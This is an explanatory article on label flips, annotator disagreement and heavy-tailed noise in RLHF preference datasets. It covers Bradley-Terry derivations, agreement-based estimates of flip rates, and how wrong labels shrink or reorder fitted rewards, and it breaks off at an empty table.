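# Label Flips, Careless Annotators and Heavy-Tailed Choice Noise in Preference Datasets

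## What does a preference dataset record, and what errors does the standard model allow for?

A preference dataset is a large set of recorded choices between two texts. Developers of language models collect these choices for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training that moves a model towards responses people like. They usually fit a reward model, which scores any response, to the choices and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Annotators get some choices wrong because they slip, skim the texts or misread the instructions, and a few answer badly on purpose.

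The Bradley-Terry model, the standard statistical description of annotators' choices, allows for only one pattern of error, in which annotators often make mistakes between responses of nearly equal quality but almost never between a good response and a terrible one. Real datasets contain choices that don't fit this pattern, and researchers have several competing descriptions of how those choices arise.

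### From one choice to a reward

Suppose a prompt asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. One response advises cold water and a mild detergent, the other recommends bleach, and the annotator prefers the first. The record holds the prompt, the two responses and a label marking the preferred one. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) represents this record as a triplet (x, y⁺, y⁻), where x is the context, y⁺ the winner and y⁻ the loser.

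Annotators often give more than a binary choice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a five-point scale that runs from a strong preference for A, through a tie, to a strong preference for B. It also describes an eight-point scale from early work on language models, which has no midpoint and so does not allow ties. Developers commonly reduce these ratings to binary labels before training the reward model. After that step, an annotator who strongly preferred A and one who barely preferred it leave identical records.

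The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and response into a single number, the reward r. The Bradley-Terry model connects rewards to choices:

P(first chosen) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the formula to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in the 1920s; Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Its link function, which turns the difference between two reward scores into a probability of choice, is the S-shaped logistic curve σ, though other curves can be used. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on their difference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility.

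Training uses the signed margin m, the reward of the response labeled the winner minus the reward of the other response. The margin is positive when the reward model scores the labeled winner higher and negative when it scores it lower. The loss for one record is −log σ(m), the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the label. The loss is about 0.05 at a margin of 3, 0.69 at 0, and 3.05 at −3.

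How strongly a record affects the fit depends on the slope of that loss. The record's pull, meaning the size of the derivative with respect to m, is σ(−m), the probability that the reward model had assigned to the opposite label. A record with a margin of 3 has a pull of 0.05, and one with a margin of −3 has a pull of 0.95. As the margin becomes more negative, the pull approaches 1. So if the annotator in the example hits the wrong key and the record favours bleach, its pull on a good reward model will be in the wrong direction and close to the maximum.

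Some developers skip the separate reward model, but the loss stays the same. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual objective of the reinforcement-learning stage: earn a high reward, minus a penalty β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. The best possible model π under that objective has a known form,

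π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is hard to compute, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it drops out of the difference. What remains is a margin made of log-probability ratios:

m = β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)].

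Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the loss −log σ(m), using this m. With β = 0.1, for instance, a model that has doubled the probability of the winning response and halved that of the losing one has a margin of about 0.14. In the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive, each record has a weight of βσ(−m). This is the reward model's weight multiplied by β, so the effect of a wrong label depends on the margin in the same way for both models.

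### Where the logistic curve comes from

The logistic link is partly a convenience, but it also follows from a simple account of how people choose, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. A person perceives the worth r of a response as b = r + noise, with fresh noise for each response. They then pick the response with the larger b. Economists call this a random utility model.

Everything then hangs on the distribution of the noise. Thurstone took it to be Gaussian, which leads to a slightly different link, the probit. The logistic link comes from Gumbel noise, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. With standard Gumbel noise, the probability that b₁ falls below some value t is

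F₁(t) = exp(−e^(r₁ − t)),

and likewise for F₂. The first response wins if b₁ takes some value t and b₂ lies below it. Adding up over all t, with f₁ the density of b₁, gives

P(b₁ > b₂) = ∫ F₂(t) f₁(t) dt = e^(r₁) ∫ e^(−t) exp(−A e^(−t)) dt, where A = e^(r₁) + e^(r₂).

The last integral equals 1/A, so the probability is e^(r₁)/(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)). Dividing top and bottom by e^(r₁) turns this into σ(r₁ − r₂).

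Hamilton and colleagues report a 1967 argument by Thompson and Singh for why perception might have Gumbel noise. The distribution of an impression tends to the normal if the impression is the average of many small stimuli, but for many kinds of stimulus it tends to the Gumbel if the impression is the strongest of them. This is hardly evidence about people who compare chatbot answers, but the model does not really need it. The derivation in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that it is enough for the difference between the two noisy scores to have a logistic distribution. The choice between Gaussian and Gumbel noise also usually matters little, since Hamilton and colleagues report that the fitted models tend to be very similar.

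The noise also sets the unit of reward. If the noise has scale τ, the choice probability is σ((r₁ − r₂)/τ), so a reward difference of 3 units is 3τ.

In these units, the model predicts that an annotator picks the response with the lower reward in 27% of cases when the reward difference is 1, in 4.7% when it is 3 and in 0.7% when it is 5. Each further unit divides the error rate by nearly e (about 2.7).

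The total number of errors can still be large if most pairs are close in reward. In an experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), labels simulated from the Bradley-Terry model differed from the noiseless labels in 33.6% of 300,000 cases. The model would give the same error rate if every pair differed in reward by about 0.68. So a third of the labels in a dataset can favour the worse response even if no annotator is careless. A high rate of apparent mistakes is therefore not evidence against the model by itself, but mistakes on pairs that are far apart in reward would be.

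### Three ways to depart from the model

Write Δ for r₁ − r₂. The simplest departure is a constant flip rate. The annotator's preference produces a choice in the Bradley-Terry way, and then, with probability ε, the record shows the reverse:

P(first chosen) = (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ).

Mis-clicks can flip labels this way, as can a bug that swaps two columns in some of the files. The error rate now never falls below ε, however bad the worse response is. If ε varies with the prompt or the responses, for example with text length or question difficulty, the flips are feature-dependent and ε(x, y₁, y₂) replaces ε in the formula.

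In general, no set of rewards can reproduce the choice probabilities that result from a constant flip rate. Take three responses A, B and C, each with a reward 3 units higher than the next. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of A against C must equal the odds of A against B times those of B against C. With a flip rate of 10%, the odds are about 6.2 to 1 for both A against B and B against C, so the model requires odds of about 39 to 1 for A against C. The actual odds are under 9 to 1. A Bradley-Terry model therefore can't fit such data exactly, and Pukdee and colleagues prove that the target of the fit is the logistic model closest to the actual choice probabilities in KL divergence.

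Heavy-tailed choice noise replaces the link itself:

P(first chosen) = F(Δ),

where F is a symmetric curve that approaches 0 and 1 slowly. An example is the Cauchy curve, F(Δ) = 1/2 + arctan(Δ)/π. The picture behind it is an annotator whose perception is mostly accurate but now and then wildly off, perhaps because a confident tone or a neat table swamps everything else. Errors still become rarer as the difference grows, only much more slowly. At large differences, doubling Δ roughly halves the Cauchy error rate, whereas it roughly squares the logistic one (turning 1 in 100 into 1 in 10,000).

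Contamination is the loosest of the three descriptions. A share ε of the data comes from some other process altogether, about which the model assumes nothing. In the form that carries the name of the statistician Peter Huber, the data follow the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ, with P the intended model and Q arbitrary. For a single choice this becomes

P(first chosen) = (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εq(x, y₁, y₂),

where q can be any function with values between 0 and 1. An annotator who always picks the longer response has q = 1 when the first response is longer and 0 when it is shorter.

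The table gives the chance that the worse response wins under each formula, with ε set to 10% in the formulas that use it. The contamination formula gives a range because q can take any value.

| Difference in reward | Bradley-Terry | Constant flip rate, 10% | Cauchy link | Contamination, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 25.0% | 24.2–34.2% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 13.8% | 10.2% | 4.3–14.3% |
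| 5 | 0.7% | 10.5% | 6.3% | 0.6–10.6% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 10.0% | 3.2% | 0.004–10.0% |

The columns are hard to tell apart on pairs with similar rewards and separate on pairs with a large difference in reward. Identifying the latter pairs is circular, because nobody observes the difference in reward, and researchers usually estimate it from the same labels whose errors are in question.

The descriptions also overlap. If a fifth of the labels come from annotators who toss a coin (ε = 20%, q = 1/2), the choice probabilities are the same as with a 10% flip rate, because half of the coin tosses give the label that the annotator's preference would have produced anyway. For the same reason, the ε of a contamination model is not the share of wrong labels. In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025), Q consists of flipped records, and the two formulas coincide.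 Random slips are spread over all annotators' work, whereas coin-tossers' errors are concentrated in their own. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the Bradley-Terry assumptions that preferences are independent across pairs, with no annotator effects, and a batch of labels from one careless person violates this assumption.

Papers define contamination differently. In *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning in general, each sample is corrupt with probability ε independently of the others, which is close to Huber's mixture. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) uses Huber's name for a harsher model, in which an attacker inspects the whole dataset and then alters the compared items as well as the labels in up to a fraction ε of the records. Because the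 attacker can pick the records where a change does the most damage, no formula for a single choice can describe this kind of corruption.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) instead puts the corruption inside the link function. Record i has choice probability σ(Δ + δᵢ), where δᵢ is nonzero for only a fraction of the records. If Δ is 3 and δᵢ is −8, the better response has a 0.7% chance of being chosen. Depending on its size and which records have it, δᵢ can represent a slip, a bias or a deliberate lie.

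### Flips, disagreements and ties

A label flip is the opposite of the choice that the annotator's true preference would have produced. Much of what looks like error in the data does not meet this definition. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives each annotator their own utility plus Gumbel noise, and the reward model is fitted only to the pooled choices. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a terse answer by 3 units and 40% prefer a chatty one by the same amount. The terse answer wins 59% of the comparisons, and a single reward function that matches this rate gives the two answers rewards only 0.37 apart. Nearly all the votes for the chatty answer are sincere, so treating them as flips would imply that 40% of the annotators are mistaken about what they like.

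*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a population with several kinds of taste as a weighted sum of Bradley-Terry models. A contamination model has the same form if its contaminating distribution, Q, is also a Bradley-Terry model, so the formula alone can't distinguish minority tastes from errors. Whether the minority component counts as noise depends on whose preferences the reward model is supposed to represent. Asking the same person again helps somewhat, because people should usually repeat a sincere preference and seldom repeat a slip. But an annotator who has misread the instructions will repeat the error.

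A forced tie occurs when an annotator finds two responses equally good but has no tie button and must pick one. The reverse label would have been just as faithful. If the two rewards really are equal, this isn't an error, because the Bradley-Terry model already predicts an even split. But an annotator may also see no difference where there is a large one, for instance between a correct proof and a subtly broken one. Measured against the reward that a competent judge would give, choosing at random is then an error, because one response is much better. Models that give ties their own probability have existed since Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970), both of which Fang and colleagues cover, but they need a dataset that records ties.

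## How many labels in real preference datasets are wrong?

No dataset records what an annotator truly preferred, so nobody can count its label flips directly. Developers instead give the same pair of responses to two people and measure how often they pick the same one, which would be half the time if both chose at random. In most published studies, agreement is between about 60% and 80%. Estimating the share of wrong labels from agreement requires assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of choices about helpfulness and harmlessness, estimates range from 15% or less to 37%.

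### How often annotators agree

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people chose the best of four texts, so random guessing would have produced 25% agreement. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time. They agreed with their hired annotators on 46% of the choices in a summarisation task and 38% in a sentiment task.

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers collected choices between two summaries and kept only annotators who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. These annotators agreed with each other on 72% of the training pairs. On a subset that the researchers also labeled heavily, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time (± 2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (± 4 points).

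The figures for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, are similar. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the contractors who labeled its training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time, although they had not taken the screening test that the first group passed.

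*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a lower figure, about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, measured on only about 320 pairs. The researchers suspected that the sample was poor, because their reward model was also several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. Anthropic had selected its crowdworkers mainly for the quality of their writing and had not filtered them by how well their choices matched anyone else's.

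Later measurements fall in a similar range. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, used university students as annotators. *HREF* (2024) found 67% agreement on average, with four choices per pair from graduates who had approval ratings above 99% on a crowdsourcing site. *TaP* (2025) compares people with language models as well as with each other. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which covers long research reports, annotators agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion.

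The HelpSteer datasets look much cleaner. Their developers measure agreement between annotators with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large differences more than small ones. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), where annotators rated single responses, kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality checks in which at least two people reviewed every annotation. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports 0.890 for 40,476 comparisons.

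Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, looked at the individual votes in part of HelpSteer3. They held out one annotator at a time and kept the cases where the remaining annotators all favoured the same response. The held-out annotator agreed with them 96.35% of the time when their preference was weak and 100% of the time when it was stronger. If each record has three votes, which fits the published counts exactly, someone dissented in only 118 of 2,467 records. Given the other studies, it would be surprising if separate first impressions agreed this often. Review probably explains part of the agreement, as it did in HelpSteer2. A reviewer who sees the first label may correct it or go along with it.

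### From agreement to a flip rate

Suppose that every pair has one true answer, and that two annotators each record the opposite with probability ε, independently of one another. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate A is

A = (1 − ε)² + ε² = 1 − 2ε(1 − ε), which gives ε = (1 − √(2A − 1))/2.

An agreement rate of 73% therefore implies a flip rate of about 16%, and 63% implies about 25%. The table applies the formula to studies that compare labels from people of the same kind. It includes *Safe RLHF* (2023), whose crowdworkers labeled responses once with a single overall preference and once with separate preferences for helpfulness and safety.

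| Study | What annotators judged | Agreement | Implied flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Summaries | 72% | 17% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Responses, training group | 72.6% | 16% |
| | Responses, second group | 77.3% | 13% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Overall preference | 61.7% | 26% |
| | Helpfulness alone | 69.0% | 19% |
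| | Safety alone | 66.5% | 21% |
| *RMB* | Helpfulness | 70% | 18% |
| | Harmlessness | 86% | 8% |
| *TaP* | Responses | nearly 80% | 11% |
| *DeepResearch RewardBench* | Research reports, before discussion | 63% | 25% |

The flip rate is always lower than the rate of disagreement, because one flip is enough to make two people disagree. The difference matters when one paper quotes a "noise rate" from another. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work for preference noise of 20% to 40%. If those figures are rates of disagreement, the formula gives flip rates of 11% to 28%.

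The table leaves out HH-RLHF because its 63% agreement rate is between two different groups, researchers and crowdworkers. If researchers flip labels at rate a and crowdworkers at rate b, the formula becomes (1 − 2a)(1 − 2b) = 2A − 1. If the two rates are equal, each is 25%. If the researchers never erred, the crowdworkers' rate would be 37%.

The summarisation study gives a reason not to treat researchers' labels as the gold standard. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, which implies a flip rate of 16%. They agreed with the hired annotators 77% of the time, which then implies a flip rate of only about 10% for the annotators. The margins of error are wide enough for the two groups to be equally good, and the researchers had picked annotators who agreed with them. Even so, these figures give little sign that the researchers were more accurate than the annotators.

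The formula can overstate error because it counts every disagreement as a label flip, including honest disagreement over pairs that are nearly equal. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly and never make careless errors. If every pair differs in reward by 1.65 units, they choose the better response 84% of the time and agree with each other 73% of the time, which matches the InstructGPT figure. Differences in taste have the same effect. If 84% of annotators sincerely prefer one response and 16% sincerely prefer the other, agreement is again 73%.

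Estimating the flip rate from annotator agreement understates error when annotators share a bias, because they agree on the wrong answer. Suppose that every annotator prefers a confident but false response in 20% of pairs, and that each one independently flips 10% of labels at random on the rest. Two annotators would agree on about 86% of pairs. If we assume all errors are independent, the estimated flip rate is about 8%, but 28% of the labels are wrong.

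### Labels from language models

Shared bias is a particular concern when language models do the labeling, because many have learned from similar text. In *TaP*, language models agree with each other on more than 90% of pairs, while people agree with each other on just under 80%. The formula would give the models a flip rate of about 5%, but some models agree with people only about 80% of the time, which implies a rate of 11%. Another model agrees with people on 90.33% of pairs, which is too often for their errors to be independent, because even a perfect annotator would match people who flip 11% of labels only 89% of the time. The model must therefore share some of their errors, unless the human labels in this comparison were pooled from several people.

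A small check in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) supports this. Researchers had three language models compare corrected versions of ungrammatical sentences and asked four people to judge 100 of the pairs. When the people reached a consensus, it matched the models' choice in 77.4% of cases where the models were unanimous, and in 57.9%, not far above chance, where the models split two to one. Unanimity among models is therefore a useful sign that a label is right, but nearly a quarter of the unanimous labels still contradicted the human consensus.

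Language models can also audit human labels. Song, Watson and colleagues did this for HH-RLHF in *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026). For each record they audited, they picked, from the records with the most similar prompts, the one that most contradicted its label. They then showed both records to Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked whether either label was wrong. Gemini faulted 14.9% of 1,490 random training records and 18.4% of random test records.

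These rates are lower than the 25% from the agreement formula, as expected if some of the disagreement between people is honest. They also depend heavily on the auditor. Song and colleagues repeated the test-set audit with Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8, and all three models gave the same verdict on only 48% of pairs, mostly because some models called labels wrong more readily than others. Gemini confirmed 191 errors in a batch of suspicious test records, but all three models judged the label wrong in only 38 records. If the same proportion held for random training records, the 15% would shrink to about 3%.

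The opposite approach is to count every label that a model would have chosen differently. Song and colleagues asked three language models to pick the better response in the HH-RLHF test set, and the models disagreed with about 37% of the human labels. Anthropic's researchers had disagreed with the crowdworkers at the same rate, though this may be a coincidence. A statistical estimate from the Hölder-DPO loss, which a later section explains, is about 25%.

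Datasets with machine-made labels aren't obviously cleaner. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback, a large synthetic dataset, often conflict with those of a specialised reward model, though this doesn't show which scores are wrong. Combining human and machine labelling may help. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), language models guided by human judgments and retrieved examples reached higher agreement than people or language models working alone.

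### Why annotators choose the wrong response

There is much less evidence on the causes of disagreement than on how often annotators agree. Nobody records which labels are slips, but discussion gives a rough idea of how many disagreements go away on a second look. The summarisation researchers agreed with each other on about 65% to 80% of pairs, depending on difficulty, and on about 95% of the pairs they had discussed. The rise from 63% to 85% in *DeepResearch RewardBench* is similar. Some of these people had presumably missed something that a colleague then pointed out, but others may just have given in.

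**Low effort.** Anthropic banned a small number of crowdworkers for very poor work but published no error rate for them. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated 900 responses from AI assistants, and an individual's ratings matched the average of the others poorly (α = 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). OpenAI's o3 model matched the human average better, at 0.58. The paper suggests that the crowdworkers knew too little about the subject or spent too little time on it, which is plausible but untested. However, in the summarisation study, leaving out the annotators with poorer agreement did not improve the reward model. If those annotators had mostly been clicking at random, removing them should have done little harm and might well have helped.

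**Instructions.** Anthropic's crowdworkers picked the more helpful response in one task and the more harmful response in another, on a very similar screen. Anyone who switched tasks but kept applying the old rule would have flipped every label, though there is no count of how often this happened. *Safe RLHF* provides better evidence that agreement depends on the question asked. Crowdworkers agreed 62% of the time when they had to weigh helpfulness and safety in a single choice, compared with 69% for a separate question about helpfulness and 67% for one about safety. Some of the disagreement on the single question probably came from people weighing the two goals differently rather than from mistakes.

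**Fatigue.** *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that changes in an annotator's state during a session may systematically distort labels, and proposes ways to audit for this. Annotators' standards may also drift over months. The summarisation researchers checked for this drift by putting the same kind of comparison into most batches, and the results stayed roughly constant. Their check would not detect an annotator tiring over the course of a day.

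Difficulty has the clearest support as an explanation for disagreement over labels. In the summarisation study, the least proficient annotators agreed with researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, while the most proficient agreed about 85% of the time on the easiest. In *HREF*, agreement between people varied from 59.5% to 74.3% across task categories.

Surface cues can mislead annotators. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, yet they often preferred responses with links that didn't work. A link looks like evidence, and few people click on it. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), researchers had a language model classify the reasons annotators wrote for their choices, and only 5.9% mentioned style. The researchers credit their instructions to focus on substance. They may be right, but people can also be swayed by a tidy layout without knowing it, and then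 they wouldn't mention it. Long responses may also lead to more errors because they tax annotators' attention, an idea that *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites from earlier work.

Xu and colleagues also list malicious label changes as a cause of flips, but they don't measure them. Agreement rates do little to reveal such changes, because an annotator who lies about some pairs looks much like one who finds them confusing.

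### Mistakes on easy pairs

Any of these causes could produce errors on pairs that are far apart in quality, but nobody knows for certain which pairs in a preference dataset those are. In psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception, the experimenter knows which pairs of stimuli are far apart.

In a typical experiment, an observer says which of two lights is brighter. As the difference in brightness grows, accuracy rises, but it often levels off a little short of 100%. Observers blink, lose concentration or press the wrong button, however obvious the answer. The share of errors that remains on trivially easy trials is the lapse rate λ. The usual model for the probability of a correct answer is

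P(correct) = 1/2 + (1/2 − λ)F(x),

where F rises from 0 to 1 as the difference x grows. At large differences the probability approaches 1 − λ, just as it approaches 1 − ε under the constant flip rate. Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function*, limited λ to between 0 and 6% in their fits. They also showed that a model which fixes λ at zero can badly misjudge the observer's sensitivity after only a few lapses.

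This is direct evidence that human error has a floor, but not of how high that floor is in preference data. People have far more opportunity to lose attention when comparing two long answers about tax law than when comparing two lights. But a psychophysics session may involve hundreds of near-identical trials, which tends to make people's minds wander.

Lapses also tend to come in runs. Ashwood and colleagues (2022), in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, found that both mice and humans switched between phases lasting tens to hundreds of trials. In some phases they attended closely to the stimulus, and in others they relied on a bias and erred often. If annotators behave this way, flip rates vary over time as well as between annotators, and a dataset's average flip rate won't match the rate in either kind of phase.

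### Are the errors spread evenly?

Disagreement varies with difficulty, but this doesn't show that the flip rate does, because honest disagreement also rises when two responses are close in quality. Xu and colleagues argue that a uniform flip rate is unrealistic and let the rate depend on response length, how predictable the text is to a language model, and the difference in reward. This is a reasonable modelling choice, but they support it by argument rather than by counting real errors.

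In HelpSteer3, Khorasani and colleagues found dissenting votes only where the other annotators had a weak preference. There were none among the 3,929 votes in the other cases, where a uniform flip rate of 1% would have produced about 40. So the published labels contain hardly any random flips on pairs that annotators found easy, either because these annotators rarely slip or because someone removed the slips before release.

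The audit of HH-RLHF also found that suspected errors were concentrated in certain records. Gemini faulted 32.4% of the training records that Song and colleagues had flagged as inconsistent with similar records, about twice the rate for randomly chosen ones. It also faulted 11.2% of the records that were most consistent with similar ones, though some of that may be Gemini's own error.

A result from the summarisation study suggests that errors are spread more evenly across pairs. Replacing a single label with the majority of three raised agreement with the researchers' own labels from 72% to 77%. If every annotator and researcher flips 17% of labels on every pair, agreement should rise to 78%. If instead half the pairs are toss-ups and people rarely err on the rest, it should rise only to 73%, because a majority vote can't settle a toss-up. The measured figure is closer to the prediction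 for evenly spread errors, although a margin of error of a few points would leave room for something in between.

### Wrong by whose standard?

These estimates compare labels with different references: a second annotator, a researcher, a majority or a language model. None of these references is the annotator's own true preference, and asking the same person again only partly reveals it.

Labels for some pairs can be checked against facts. When Song and colleagues audited top-rated responses in HelpSteer2, they found invented citations and wrong calendar dates. If the instructions asked for accuracy, giving those responses top ratings was a mistake, whatever the annotator's taste. But many prompts ask for advice, a story or a rewrite, where a label can differ from other people's without being wrong.

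## What do wrong labels do to a logistic fit?

A wrong label affects a logistic fit more the further apart the two responses are, and barely affects it when they are nearly equal. Wrong labels make the fit shrink the differences between rewards, especially the large ones. If flips also depend on something like length, the fit assigns length a value it doesn't have, and collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't correct this.

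### The pull of a surprising label

In a logistic fit, a record with signed margin m has weight σ(−m) in the gradient. This weight keeps rising towards 1 as the label becomes less likely under the model, so even extremely implausible labels still influence the fit.

The probit link replaces σ with Φ, the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Its pull is φ(m)/Φ(m), where φ is the standard normal density. At very negative margins this ratio is close to −m, so it grows without limit as the margin falls.

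| Signed margin | Logistic pull | Probit pull |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 3.28 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 5.19 |
| −10 | 1.00 | 10.10 |

A margin of 3 isn't quite comparable between the two columns, because the two noise distributions have different spreads, but the probit's pull keeps growing with the margin whatever the units. With the Cauchy link, the pull eventually falls back towards zero.

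A wrong label has a pull of at most 1, but correct labels on an easy pair have almost none. If the fitted difference is Δ, a wrong label has a pull of σ(Δ) and a correct one has a pull of σ(−Δ), so the ratio between them is e^Δ. At a difference of 5, one wrong label cancels about 148 correct ones. This does no harm if annotators err once in 149 such choices, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. If they err once in 50, the fit for that pair settles at a difference of log 49, or about 3.9.

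Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, express the same fact in terms of the likelihood, showing that reversing a label changes the log-likelihood by exactly |Δ|. They study language models as judges. In simulations, every judge agreed with human choices 60% of the time, but the judges erred on different pairs. The more a judge's errors fell on pairs that were far apart, the worse the ranking from a Bradley-Terry fit. They also tested real judges on two sets of school texts by reversing the order of presentation and checking whether the verdict stayed the same. Consistency on the pairs furthest apart had a correlation of 0.90 with the accuracy of the final ranking, compared with 0.25 for the closest pairs. The difference is large, though it is based on only 12 combinations of judge and dataset.

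### Wrong labels on extreme pairs

Suppose the reward is linear, r(x, y) = θ·f(x, y), where f lists features such as length or number of citations and θ holds their weights. Let z be the winner's features minus the loser's, so that m = θ·z. The gradient of the loss with respect to θ is then −σ(−m)z. A record's effect on the weights is therefore its pull, σ(−m), which never exceeds 1, times its feature difference, z, which has no upper limit.

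Statisticians measure this effect with the influence function. Let θ(P) be the weights that the fit would reach with unlimited data from a distribution P. Replace a tiny share ε of that data with copies of one record, and see how far the weights move per unit of ε:

IF(z) = lim (ε→0) [θ((1 − ε)P + ε·record) − θ(P)]/ε.

For the logistic fit this works out as

IF(z) = J⁻¹σ(−m)z, where J = E[σ(m)σ(−m)zzᵀ].

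Victoria-Feser (2000), in *Robust Logistic Regression for Binomial Responses*, derives the equivalent formula for ordinary yes/no data and notes that the influence is bounded in the label but unbounded in the features. She warns that, despite the bound on the label's influence, wrong labels bias the fit even when the features are unremarkable.

The matrix J helps explain why. It measures how much information the data provide about the weights, and easy pairs provide little. For a single pair that annotators compare repeatedly, the influence of a wrong label is −(1 + e^Δ), which is −3.7 at a true difference of 1 and −55.6 at a difference of 4. If 1% of the labels are wrong, the fitted difference falls by 0.04 when the true difference is 1 and by 0.45 when it is 4. The formula predicts 0.56 for the larger difference because it is accurate only when the share of wrong labels is very small.

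Extreme outliers can shrink the weights of a logistic regression towards zero. Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002), in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, proved that two well-placed wrong labels per feature are enough to do this, whatever the size of the dataset. They also proved that adding outliers can't send the weights to infinity, as a single outlier can in linear regression. They added one mislabeled observation to a medical dataset with 39 observations and moved its features further and further out. The weights shrank towards zero, and the share of observations that the model classified correctly fell close to 50%. The standard errors don't explode when this happens, so the usual output gives little warning.

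Milder errors have less predictable effects. Victoria-Feser's *Robust Inference with Binary Data* (2002) reports simulations with 50 or 100 observations in which 1% of wrong labels could bias the fit. With different true weights, the fit stayed almost unbiased with up to 5% of labels wrong, and she had no explanation for the difference.

Extreme feature differences may be less of a problem for reward models built on language models, because many of these networks rescale their representations to a standard length. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, measured this length in Llama-3.1-8B on short statements and found that it varied by less than 1%. If the last layer of a reward model receives such a representation, the feature difference z can't be longer than twice the standard length. This bound doesn't cover the earlier layers, though,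 which training usually changes too.

### How uniform flips shrink rewards

No label needs to be extreme for the fit to go wrong. Suppose annotators compare one pair many times, with a true difference Δ and a constant flip rate ε. The logistic fit matches the frequency of the recorded choices, so the fitted difference is

logit(ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ)), where logit(p) = log[p/(1 − p)].

With ε = 0.1, the formula gives these values:

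| True difference | Fitted difference | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 79% |
| 1 | 0.78 | 78% |
| 2 | 1.42 | 71% |
| 4 | 2.05 | 51% |
| 8 | 2.19 | 27% |

With a flip rate of 10%, the recorded choices favour the better response at most 90% of the time, so no fitted difference can exceed log 9, or 2.20. For a flip rate of ε, the ceiling is log[(1 − ε)/ε], which is 4.60 at 1% and 1.10 at 25%, the rate implied by annotator agreement for HH-RLHF. That rate also includes honest disagreement, so the true ceiling for HH-RLHF is probably higher.

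The formula increases with Δ whenever ε is below one half. So uniform flips never make the worse response in a pair look better, provided annotators compare that pair directly and often enough.

### How uniform flips can reverse a ranking

Wrong labels can change the order in which a logistic fit ranks two responses that annotators never compared directly. For example, four responses to one prompt might have true rewards of 4 for A, 3.5 for B, 1.75 for D and 0 for C. Annotators compare A with C, B with D, and D with C, many times each, and 10% of the labels flip.

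The difference between A and C shrinks from 4 to 2.05. B is 3.5 above C, but the data link them through two steps of 1.75, and each step shrinks only to 1.27. If C keeps a reward of 0, the fit gives A a reward of 2.05 and B a reward of 2.55. The fit therefore ranks B above A, even though most of the recorded choices for each compared pair favour the better response.

The fit shows no sign of trouble either. The three comparisons form a chain without a loop, so the fitted rewards reproduce all three choice frequencies exactly. A fourth comparison, A with B, closes the loop. The four frequencies then contradict each other, and the fit has to compromise:

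| Response | True reward | Fit to three pairs | Fit with A–B added |
|---|---|---|---|
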